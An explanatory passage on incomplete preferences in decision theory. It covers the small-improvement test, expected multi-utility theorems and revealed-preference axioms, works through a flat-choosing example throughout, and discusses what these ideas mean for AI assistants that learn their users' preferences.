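# How AI assistants can learn from and act for people with incomplete preferences

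## What does it mean for a person's preferences to be incomplete?

A person's preferences are incomplete when, for at least one pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. For example, someone looking for a home may learn everything about a large flat far from work and a cramped one close to it, and still be unable to say which they would rather have. Economists and philosophers have written about such cases since the 1940s, mostly as a difficulty for the theory of rational choice. The cases now also matter to people who build AI assistants, which search, advise, and book or buy things for users.

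An assistant of this sort infers its user's preferences from what the user says and chooses, recommends options based on those preferences, and sometimes acts without checking with the user first. When the user does not rank two options against each other, the assistant has no ranking to infer, no single best option to recommend, and, when it acts, no preference that favours one action over the other.

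Most decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or finds them equally desirable. Some of the theory's most important contributors had doubts about this assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms in 1944, granted that it might be more realistic to allow for someone "neither able to state which of two alternatives he prefers" nor able to call the two equally desirable. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without the assumption and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) quote this question at the start of their experimental study, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*.

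### Preference, indifference and incomparability

The formal account starts from weak preference. Write x ≽ y when the person holds x to be at least as good as y. Strict preference and indifference follow from it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006):

- x ≻ y (strict preference) when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not;
- x ∼ y (indifference) when both hold.

Theorists usually add two conditions. Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Completeness requires that for any two options x and y, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. Economists often define rationality as completeness plus transitivity.

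For a given pair, each of the statements x ≽ y and y ≽ x may hold or fail. If just one holds, the person strictly prefers one of the options. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, x and y are incomparable for that person, and this is the case that completeness excludes. So the answer "I prefer neither" is ambiguous: it fits indifference, and it fits incomparability just as well. (Incomparability in this sense is a fact about somebody's preferences. Whether the options themselves are beyond comparison in value is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.)

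Incompleteness is often harmless. Someone who must choose one of five objects, and who prefers the first to all the others, does not need to rank the remaining four. An unranked pair of options starts to matter when the person does not prefer any third option to either of them.

### A user choosing a flat

Consider a user who is choosing a flat and cares about two things, space and commute. Each flat has a score from 0 to 10 on both, and a high commute score means a short journey. The user is sure that both things count but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Any weight w on space from 0.3 to 0.7 seems acceptable, and no weight in that range seems more correct than another. At a given weight, a flat's overall score is

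w × space + (1 − w) × commute.

The user weakly prefers one flat to another when the first scores at least as high as the second at every acceptable weight. The same rule applies to any set of utility functions.

| Flat | Space | Commute | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| A+ | 8.5 | 3 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 6.85 |
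| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At w = 0.3, where the commute counts for more, B scores 6.5 and A scores 4.5. At w = 0.7, the scores swap. Neither flat scores at least as high as the other at every weight in the range, so A and B are incomparable for this user. C, the middling flat, scores 5 at every weight. It scores higher than A but lower than B at w = 0.3, and the reverse at w = 0.7, so the user does not rank it against either.

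Having two criteria does not by itself make a person's preferences incomplete. Another user who cares about space and commute but always weighs them equally would give A and B the same score, 5.5, and be indifferent between them, so that user's preferences are complete. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a shopper comparing a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. The shopper may be indifferent between the bundles or find them incomparable, depending on the shopper's preferences and not on anything about apples and oranges as such. The user with the range of weights can also still rank some pairs of flats where each is better on one criterion. A flat with 9 for space and 2.9 for commute is slightly worse than A on commute, but it scores higher overall at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so the user prefers it.

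### The small-improvement test

If asked, both users would report no preference between A and B, but a small improvement to A shows how they differ. Suppose A's landlord adds some storage, which raises its space score to 8.5, and call the improved flat A+. The user with the fixed weight of 0.5 now prefers A+ to B, by 5.75 to 5.5. The user with the range of weights prefers A+ to A, since it has more space and the same commute, but still does not prefer A+ to B, because at w = 0.3, A+ scores 4.65 and B scores 6.5.

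The test relies only on transitivity. Suppose a person is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the preference for A+ over A. The person must therefore strictly prefer A+ to B. So someone who prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B is not indifferent between A and B.

In 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument using the example of a person who could do well either in law or as a clarinettist. The person ranks neither career above the other, and a slightly better legal career does not seem to beat the musical one. Ruth Chang later named this the Small Improvement Argument. The version about preferences is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage's 1954 work contains a hint of it, and R. Duncan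 Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa, stated it fully in 1958.

The test can give the wrong result when people cannot perceive small differences. In a well-known example, 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person may count each neighbouring pair as equally good yet clearly prefer one end of the row to the other. Such indifference is not transitive, and the proof above fails for it. Suppose a person has a single utility for flats but notices a difference only when it exceeds 0.4. If A is worth 5.5 to them, B 5.7 and A+ 6.0, they will prefer A+ to A and report no preference in the other two comparisons, exactly as if A and B were incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call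 this a limit of discernibility and model it separately from the case of a person with several competing utilities.

A bigger improvement distinguishes incomplete preferences from a failure to notice small differences. If A improves by more than twice the smallest noticeable step, a person who merely failed to notice a difference must come to prefer it to B. The user with the range of weights need not. Even if A scored the full 10 for space, B would still win at w = 0.3, by 6.5 to 5.1. If only A's commute score improved instead, it would have to rise from 3 to nearly 5.9 before this user preferred A to B. Some philosophers also object that it may be vague which option is better, rather than false that either is, but this objection concerns how to explain the user's answers and doesn't change them.

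Software that reduces each flat to one number cannot represent the difference between the two users, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Wang argues that the usual alternative, Pareto optimisation, also fails to distinguish them. It keeps every option that no other option matches or beats on every criterion. Both A and B pass this filter, whether the user is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable.

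### Four things that resemble incompleteness

An assistant has only words and choices to go on, and quite different conditions in a user can produce the same ones.

The user's preferences may be complete, with only the assistant uncertain about them. Suppose the user has a settled weight of 0.6 and so prefers A to B, by 6 to 5, while the assistant knows only that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. The assistant's arithmetic then matches the table above, but one well-chosen question would reveal that the user prefers A. In the assistance game, a standard model of this situation, a machine serves a person whose utility function only that person knows. Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to a person who has several utility functions at once. A machine that learned everything about such a person would still have the whole range of weights, not a single one.

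Instructions also leave things out. A user who asks for "a two-bedroom flat near the station" may have firm views on ground floors but not mention them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on questions that a set of stated preferences sometimes did not settle. The models came closest to their usual accuracy when an option was missing from the list, and fell furthest short when nothing was missing but the preferences still implied no ranking. When neither of two bundles of goods dominated the other item by item, all four models almost always ranked the bundles by the best item in each, even when the losing bundle held 20 items and the winning one held a single item. They seldom flagged this rule as an assumption. Letting the models write code did not help with these comparisons, because they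 built the same assumption into the program. Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped, though on one type of question it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the matter.

The correct reply to Hosseini and colleagues' unanswerable questions was that nothing settles the ranking. That reply is right both when a user has left something unsaid and when the user has no ranking to state. Their results therefore show how readily the models supplied a ranking anyway, but not whether the models could distinguish between these two cases.

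Incomparability can also look like error if the user has to pick something. People misread descriptions and click the wrong button, so the user with the settled weight of 0.6 may occasionally pick B by accident, and would take it back on noticing. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a user who finds A and B incomparable settles each forced choice with whatever weight comes to mind at that moment. The choice then reverses from one occasion to the next, and the user looks error-prone to the assistant. However, the two kinds of reversal occur between different pairs of options. On the usual models of error, slips are most common between options with close scores, such as A and A+. The user with the range of weights never picks A over A+, whatever weight comes to mind, but wavers between A and B, which are very different flats.

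Finally, changing preferences are different from incomplete ones, because incompleteness concerns what a person prefers at one time. A user who prefers A in March and B in June, after their employer has moved offices, may have had a complete ranking on both dates. The two are harder to tell apart when asking someone to choose changes their preferences. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which participants chose between headsets. The experiments gave some evidence that participants who had to choose every time formed preferences by introspection as they went along, with no new information about the headsets.

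### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

More information can close some gaps in a user's own preferences but not others. The economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness tentative when it comes from limited information and assertive when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. If the user discovers a direct train from A that raises its commute score to 6, A beats B at every acceptable weight, and the earlier hesitation was tentative. If there is no such train and the scores are already right, the hesitation is assertive. It comes from the user's unsettled weights, and more facts about the flats will not resolve it.

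Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies. The person may be unsure how likely they are to fall ill, in which case information might help. Or they may be unsure how much risk they are willing to bear, in which case Nielsen and Rigotti warn that the information would be wasted. An observer would find it hard to tell these two conditions apart. Costa-Gomes and colleagues let participants in one experiment try headsets before making a final choice, and gave participants in a later experiment no new information. Even so, they concede that delaying the choice does not by itself show that a participant's preferences are incomplete.

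"Genuine" incompleteness here means assertive incompleteness, where the person would neither rank one option above the other nor be indifferent between them, even with all the relevant facts. Some philosophers doubt that this ever happens. They think a person always has a complete ranking, and that people who hesitate don't know what theirs is. Wang calls this a minority position and sets it aside. Even if it were true, it would make little difference to an assistant, because the assistant can't ask users about a ranking that they couldn't find by any amount of reflection.

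A person may later resolve a genuine gap in their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person could close in several different ways from gaps that they cannot close at all. It gives the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda as a possible example of the second kind. Gaps in preferences between flats are usually easier to close. The user might think it over, decide to prioritise short journeys this year, and settle on a weight of 0.35. They could as easily have settled on 0.65, and in neither case would they have discovered a preference they already held.

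## How can incomplete preferences be represented by utilities?

The flat example supplied the user's range of weights. Real users have preferences, but no range of weights that an assistant could look up. Whether some set of utility functions fits those preferences is a separate question. Economists have answered it for most cases by removing the completeness axiom from the standard theorem for complete preferences.

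### One utility for complete preferences

Expected utility theory concerns lotteries, which are options that yield different prizes with known probabilities. A user who has a 60% chance of getting flat A, and will otherwise live in B, faces a lottery over the two flats. Besides completeness and transitivity, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed two things about a person's preferences over lotteries. The first, independence, concerns mixing two lotteries p and q with the same third lottery r. Whatever the probability t of keeping the original lottery, as long as it is above 0 and below 1,

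tp + (1 − t)r ≽ tq + (1 − t)r exactly when p ≽ q.

Under the independence axiom, a person who prefers p to q still does so when there is a fixed chance that r will replace whichever one they pick. The axiom concerns chances and would be a poor assumption about blends. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) notes that few people satisfy it when the mixtures are proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. The other assumption, continuity, requires that if a weak preference holds at every step of a converging sequence of lotteries, it also holds at the limit.

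Write u(p) for the expected utility of p, which is the utility of each prize times its probability, added up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that

p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q).

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Aumann's single utility

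Aumann dropped completeness and looked for a single utility function with two properties:

- if p ≻ q, then u(p) > u(q);
- if p ∼ q, then u(p) = u(q).

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls such a function an Aumann utility. Aumann proved that one exists if the number of prizes is finite and a mild continuity condition holds. With infinitely many prizes, one may not exist, as Kannai (1963) showed by counterexample in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that another theorem in the original paper was false as stated, and repaired it with stronger assumptions.

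For the user choosing a flat, the score at w = 0.5 is an Aumann utility because whenever the user prefers one flat to another, the preferred flat scores higher at 0.5. The gap between two flats' scores changes linearly as w moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so if it is never negative and is positive somewhere in that range, it must be positive at 0.5.

A higher score does not imply a preference. At w = 0.5, A+ scores higher than B and A scores the same as B, although both pairs are incomparable for this user. Somebody who had only the 0.5 scores could not tell which differences in score reflect a preference. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 would also give Aumann utilities, but one would rank B above A and the other would rank A above B.

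A single Aumann utility is still useful. Any option that maximises it is undominated, because an option the user strictly preferred would score higher. An assistant with such a function can therefore always find an acceptable option, but it cannot tell when the user would have found another option just as acceptable.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

Recovering the unranked pairs requires more than one utility function. McCarthy and colleagues trace this idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who mentioned it but did not develop it. Economists now use the result from *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001; journal version 2004).

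Let the prizes form a compact metric space X. This means that there is a distance between any two prizes, and that every infinite sequence of prizes has a subsequence that converges to a prize in X. Any finite list of flats qualifies, and so does the set of all rents from £500 to £2,000. Let ≽ be a relation on the lotteries over X. Then the following two statements are equivalent:

1. The relation ≽ is reflexive (p ≽ p for every p) and transitive, satisfies independence, and has a closed graph: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.
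2. There is a set U of continuous utility functions on X such that, for all lotteries p and q, p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

Convergence here means that the expected value of every continuous function converges. With finitely many prizes, it simply means that each probability converges.

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, suggest thinking of a person with such preferences as several "rational selves", each with complete preferences, who must all agree on a ranking. They contrast this with a rule that needs only one self to agree, so that p counts as at least as good as q when some u in U gives p at least as much utility as q. That rule ranks every pair, but it breaks transitivity. In the flats example, it makes A at least as good as B (at w = 0.7) and B at least as good as A+ (at w = 0.3). Transitivity would then require A to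 be at least as good as A+, but it isn't at any weight.

A user's preferences over the flats alone may not determine their preferences over lotteries. Suppose the user judges lotteries by their expected score at each weight. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5.5 at both w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, while C scores 5 at both. The user therefore prefers the coin toss to C, although they prefer neither A nor B to C. Evren points out that multi-utility representations allow this pattern, whereas a rival model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, which gives each option an interval of utilities, excludes it.

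### Why the theorem holds for finitely many prizes

With n prizes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities, and the difference p − q between two lotteries is a list of n numbers that add up to zero. The proof turns preferences into a shape made of these differences, then describes the shape by its flat boundaries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) state the geometry compactly in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*.

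The first step shows that a person's ranking of p and q depends only on p − q. Suppose p ≽ q and p − q = p′ − q′, so p + q′ = p′ + q. By independence, ½p + ½q′ ≽ ½q + ½q′. The left-hand side equals ½p′ + ½q, so ½p′ + ½q ≽ ½q′ + ½q. Independence also lets us remove the common half, ½q, which gives p′ ≽ q′. The ranking does not depend on the size of p − q, because mixing p and q with the same third lottery shrinks the difference without changing the ranking.

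Now let C be the set of all differences p − q for which p ≽ q, together with all their non-negative multiples. By the first step, p ≽ q exactly when p − q is in C. The axioms give C its shape:

- C is a cone, because it contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members.
- C is convex. If p ≽ q and p′ ≽ q′, then independence gives ½p + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½p′ and ½q + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½q′. By transitivity, ½p + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½q′, so the sum of the two differences is also in C.
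- C is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary.

The last property is the hardest to prove, because the differences in a sequence could shrink towards zero while their multipliers grow. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, avoids this by writing each member of C as α(p − q), where p and q have no prize in common. The multiplier α is then the sum of the member's positive entries. If a sequence of members converges to a nonzero limit, the multipliers and both lotteries converge too, and the closed-graph axiom implies that the limit is in C.

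A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat plane through the origin. This is a consequence of the separating hyperplane theorem: for any point outside C, some plane has C on one side and that point strictly on the other. Each half-space consists of the lists x that satisfy

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ ≥ 0

for some fixed numbers u₁ to uₙ. These numbers assign one value to each prize, so they are a utility function. For x = p − q, the sum is u(p) − u(q). Hence p ≽ q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u whose half-space contains C, and these functions form the utility set.

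The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem follows as a special case. If preferences are complete, x or −x is in C for every difference x. Unless the person is indifferent between all lotteries, C must then be a half-space, and a single utility function describes it.

### How far the preferences determine the utility set

More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. One can expand any such set by including every function that can be made from its members by multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, adding functions together and taking limits. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they expand to the same larger set, which contains every utility function that respects all of the person's weak preferences.

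In the flat example, the procedure reduces the range of weights to its two ends, w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. The score at any weight in between is a weighted average of the scores at the two ends. At w = 0.5, for example, it is their simple average. A flat that scores at least as high as another at both ends therefore does so at every weight in between. This means the two functions at the ends represent the user's preferences completely, and an assistant needs only two comparisons for each pair of flats. It needs both, because with w = 0.3 alone the user would appear to prefer B to A.

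Adding a weight from outside the range does change the preferences. Suppose a flat D scores 8.7 for space and 2.7 for commute. D ties with A at w = 0.3, where both score 4.5, and leads by 6.9 to 6.5 at w = 0.7, so the user prefers D. But at w = 0.2, A scores 4.0 and D scores 3.9, so including that weight would leave A and D unranked.

D also shows a drawback of using only the two end weights. The score at w = 0.3 is not an Aumann utility, because it gives A and D the same number although the user strictly prefers D. An assistant that maximised this score alone might recommend A when D was available. Evren shows that the utility set in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues usually includes some functions that miss strict preferences in this way. Using all the weights strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 avoids the problem and represents the same preferences, but no finite selection of those weights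 is enough to represent them.

### Options without risk

Someone comparing flat listings is usually comparing riskless options rather than lotteries, so independence doesn't apply and a representation is easier to find. Any reflexive and transitive relation can be represented by a set of utility functions. The set has one function for each option z, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so every function gives x at least as much as y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for z = y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. For the flats, the function for A gives 1 to A and A+, and 0 to B and C.

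These functions represent the preferences, but they jump from 0 to 1, and there are as many of them as there are options. Economists have therefore asked when the utilities can be continuous, or finite in number. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) gives continuous representations for preferences that are "not too incomplete", combining the utilities into a single vector-valued function. *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) shows that the requirements are generally surprisingly weak, except when the set of functions has to be finite.

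### How many utilities are needed?

For a finite list of options with no indifference between them, the smallest number of utilities that can represent the preferences is their order dimension. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced this concept in 1941 as the smallest number of complete rankings that together agree on exactly the pairs the person ranks. For the four flats, it is two. The ranking at w = 0.3 is B, C, A+, A, and the ranking at w = 0.7 is A+, A, C, B. They agree only that A+ is better than A, which is the user's only preference among the four.

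Other preferences need many more. Consider a user who likes balconies, gardens and parking, and prefers one flat to another only if it has everything the other has and something else besides. This user does not rank a flat with just a balcony against one with a garden and parking. Some utility must therefore place the balcony-only flat above the garden-and-parking flat. Likewise, some utility must place the garden-only flat above the flat with a balcony and parking. No single utility can do both, since it would have to satisfy

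balcony only > garden and parking ≥ garden only > balcony and parking ≥ balcony only.

The parking-only flat requires a third utility for the same reason. With ten amenities, the ten flats that have exactly one amenity and the ten that lack exactly one together require ten utilities, the most that any twenty options can require.

Finding the minimum is hard in general. There are fast ways to check whether two rankings are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method does it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. The difficulty comes from the kind of conflict in the balcony example. For each unranked pair, one ranking must put the first option above the second and another must do the reverse, and these demands must be divided so that no ranking receives a conflicting set. This resembles colouring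 a map so that no two neighbours share a colour, which is easy to check with two colours and hard with three. An assistant can usually avoid the problem, because a utility set with more functions than necessary represents the preferences equally well and only requires more comparisons.

For preferences over lotteries, a finite set of utilities may not be enough. Suppose the user also cares about noise, so that each acceptable set of weights is a point in a triangle. If the acceptable points form a polygon, the utilities at its corners are enough, just as those at the two ends of the range were, but if the points form a disc, no finite set is enough. Danan and colleagues mention an additional axiom, due to Dubra and Ok, that characterizes the preferences for which a finite set is enough.

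### Many tastes or many beliefs

So far only the user's tastes have been unsettled, but their beliefs can be too, as with the insurance buyer who does not know how likely they are to fall ill. Truman Bewley's 1986 model represents such a person with a single utility function and a set of probability distributions. The person prefers one option to another when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set.

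Suppose a second user has a settled weight of 0.4, and a direct train line may open near A, which would raise A's commute score from 3 to 6. For this user, B scores 6, while A scores 6.8 if the line opens and 5 if it doesn't. If π is the probability that it opens, A's expected score is 5 + 1.8π, which exceeds 6 when π is above about 0.56. If the user considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 reasonable, they don't rank the two flats, even though their tastes are settled.

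Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two conditions "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". They represent the first by Bewley's model and the second by a single probability distribution with a set of utilities, and they supply axioms for the second representation. A person may have both kinds of indecisiveness. According to the survey *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni's 2013 model covers this case with a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. In the simplest version, every distribution is paired with every utility. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses this version for pricing, where r utilities and s distributions give rs combinations to check.

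An assistant could tell which condition it is dealing with by asking two kinds of question, because the models imply different answers to them. The first kind removes the uncertainty, such as "If you knew the line was going to open, which flat would you want? And if you knew it wasn't?" A user with a single utility function can answer both. The second kind keeps the prize fixed and varies the event, such as "Would you rather win £100 if the line opens, or if a coin lands heads?" A user with a single probability distribution can answer this even if their views on space and commuting are unsettled, since all of their utility functions rank £100 above nothing.

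For the second user, the assistant should look for information about the train line. Even an inconclusive planning report would put A ahead, with an expected score of at least 6.08, if it raised the lowest reasonable probability of the line opening from 0.4 to 0.6. For the original user, with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, news about the line puts A ahead only if it makes the opening almost certain. If the line is cancelled, only the gap in tastes remains.

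### Continuity and very large sets of prizes

Two versions of continuity that each look harmless can together rule out incomplete preferences, so it matters which one is assumed, even though Hara and colleagues describe continuity as a condition that no experiment can test. The closed-graph axiom preserves weak preferences in the limit. The Archimedean axiom preserves strict preferences under small changes, so if p ≻ q, then p mixed with a small enough chance of any third lottery is still strictly better than q. David Schmeidler proved a general theorem of this kind in 1971. Juan Dubra proved a version for lotteries in 2011, which shows that if a person's preferences satisfy independence and both kinds of continuity, and the person strictly prefers at least one lottery to another, then their preferences are complete.

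To see why, suppose a person strictly prefers lottery p to q, and we gradually replace p with a lottery r that they do not prefer to q. Closed continuity implies that there is a last mixture at least as good as q, while the Archimedean axiom implies that there is no last mixture strictly better than q. The strict preference can therefore end only at a mixture exactly as good as q, never by passing directly into incomparability. The user choosing a flat violates the Archimedean axiom because their preference does pass directly into incomparability. They prefer D to A, but if D's commute score is even slightly below 2.7, D falls behind A at w = 0.3 and the two become incomparable.

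A theory of incomplete preferences has to give up one of the two conditions. Dubra and colleagues keep the closed graph, while Evren keeps a condition on strict preferences and obtains a utility set in which every function is an Aumann utility, so a strict preference requires a higher score under every function. On Evren's approach, a user with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 would not prefer D to A, because the two tie at 0.3. For the flats, the two approaches differ only over ties like this at the edge of the range, and an assistant is unlikely ever to detect such ties.

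The choice of axiom matters more when there are very many possible prizes. Dubra and colleagues left open whether a weaker condition could replace the closed graph. One candidate is mixture continuity, which concerns only changes in the proportions of a mixture of two fixed lotteries. McCarthy and colleagues proved that this is enough when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as it does with any finite list of prizes. They also proved that every space of uncountable dimension has some preferences that satisfy independence and mixture continuity but have no multi-utility representation. Leonetti used a different continuity condition for lotteries with finitely many outcomes and found that the representation always exists if the possible prizes are countable, but can fail if they are not. Mixture continuity is therefore enough for an assistant comparing a finite list of flats. If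 a model lets rent be any real number, mixture continuity allows some preferences that have no multi-utility representation, and the stronger closed-graph axiom is needed to exclude them.

### When the utilities rank two options differently

The representation identifies A and B as unranked, but none of these theorems includes a rule for choosing between them.

The user's preferences do not determine a single average of the utilities, so averaging does not settle the choice between flats A and B. The average of the scores at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 is the score at w = 0.5, where A and B tie. Multiplying the first function by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but moves the average to a weight of about 0.34, where B wins easily. Multiplying the second by ten instead makes A win. The preferences also do not determine how many functions favour each flat. Adding the functions at 0.31, 0.32 and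 0.33 to the set leaves the preferences unchanged, but four functions then favour B and only one favours A. To predict what people do in such cases, Bewley's model needs a separate assumption that they keep to their current plan unless they prefer something else to it.

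## Can choices alone reveal that a preference is incomplete?

An assistant sees only what its user picks, not the user's preferences. Suppose the user compares two flats, A and B, and picks A. They may prefer A, but they may also be indifferent between the flats, or find them incomparable, and have picked A only because they needed somewhere to live. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that whatever an undecided person picks from a pair, someone with complete preferences could have picked too. Danan's remedy is to let people postpone the choice at a small cost.

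A common definition of revealed preference counts x as at least as good as y whenever the person chooses x from the pair. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) notes that this relation is complete whatever the person chooses, since they always choose something. To find evidence of incompleteness, an observer needs choices from several overlapping menus, and preferably more than one pick from each.

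### Choice sets and the weak axiom

A choice correspondence c assigns to each menu S the non-empty set c(S) of all options in S that the person would be content to take. One way to learn these sets is to let people tick several options. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) pays a small bonus for each tick and then draws one of the ticked options at random, so that someone indifferent between two options has a reason to tick both. Because the bonus can also tempt people to tick slightly worse options, Bouacida also collects answers without it and takes the true set to lie between the two sets of ticked options.

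The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is the standard consistency condition on choice sets:

If a person chooses x from a menu that contains y, then whenever they choose y from a menu that contains x, they also choose x.

Suppose there are finitely many options and we know what a person chooses from every menu. A preference fits these choices if the person always chooses all the options it ranks best on the menu. Some complete and transitive preference fits the choices exactly when they satisfy WARP, so a violation rules out every such preference.

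Suppose that the two users from the small-improvement test choose every flat to which they prefer no other flat on offer.

| Menu | User with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | User with a fixed weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A+, A | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+, B | A+ |
| A+, A, B | A+, B | A+ |

The fixed-weight user satisfies WARP, but the other user violates it. They choose A when only A and B are available, but B from the menu of three. Given these choices, WARP requires them to choose A from the menu of three as well.

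### The weaker axiom of Eliaz and Ok

A WARP violation might mean only that the person chooses haphazardly. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, replaced WARP with a weaker condition that still excludes most haphazard choices. They called it the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority:

For any option y in a menu S, if every x that the person chooses from S also appears in some menu from which they choose y, then they choose y from S.

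Under WARP, the user must choose an available option y from a menu if they ever choose y when at least one of the options they chose from that menu is present. This axiom requires them to choose y only if, for each chosen option, they choose y from some menu containing it. In the menu of three, the user chooses A+ and B. They choose A alongside B in the first menu, but never choose A when A+ is available, so the axiom does not require them to choose A from the three. Their other choices satisfy it too.

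Lombardi (2010), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority Characterize?*, describes the condition as meaning that each rejected option is worse than some chosen option. With complete preferences, each rejected option would be worse than every chosen one.

Eliaz and Ok proved that, for a finite list of options with every menu observed, the axiom holds exactly when there is a transitive, possibly incomplete preference such that the person always chooses all the undominated options. Such a preference implies the axiom because any dominated option in a finite menu is worse than some undominated one. The proof of the converse defines x ≻ y to mean that the person chooses only x from {x, y}.

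1. If the person chooses x from S, nothing in S is strictly preferred to x. For any y in S, they have chosen x with y available, so the axiom requires them to choose x from {x, y}.
2. If nothing in S is strictly preferred to x, the person chooses x from S. They choose x from {x, y} for every y in S, including every y that they choose from S, so the axiom applies.
3. The relation ≻ is transitive. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. By step 1, the person chooses neither y nor z from {x, y, z}, so they choose only x. If they chose z from {x, z}, the axiom would require them to choose z from the menu of three as well. Hence x ≻ z.

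### Separating indifference from incomparability

The proof recovers only strict preferences, so sorting the remaining pairs into indifferent and incomparable ones requires a further rule. Under Eliaz and Ok's rule, two options are indifferent when whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. A preference relation that follows this rule is called regular. For the flats, A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are incomparable. This is the small-improvement test, applied to the user's choices from sets of options instead of the user's own report.

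A verdict of incomparability is more secure than a verdict of indifference. If a transitive preference produced the choices, the user cannot be indifferent between A and B. But a verdict of indifference may mean only that the list contains no option that would separate the pair. Suppose we add the middling flat C. The user does not rank B or C against any of the other flats, so the rule counts B and C as indifferent. In fact the user finds them incomparable, and adding an improved version of either would reveal this.

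*Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), by Mauricio Ribeiro and Gil Riella, shows that if any possibly incomplete preference fits a person's choices, so does a regular one. Assuming regularity therefore rules out no further choices. Ribeiro's *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental* (2016) shows that each set of strict preferences has exactly one regular version, which treats a pair as indifferent whenever transitivity permits. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) points out that the same choices also fit the opposite default, in which the person is never indifferent between two options and cannot compare the ones they do not rank.

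Both verdicts also depend on the person choosing all the undominated options, but someone with incomplete preferences may not do so. An option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals can draw people towards that rival, which is called the attraction effect. If A's presence draws the user towards A+, they may choose both flats from {A+, B} but only A+ from {A+, A, B}. These choices violate even the weaker axiom. Yet *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) presents a model in which incomplete preferences help to explain the attraction effect. So failing Eliaz and Ok's test is not evidence that a person's preferences are complete.

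### Differences too small to notice

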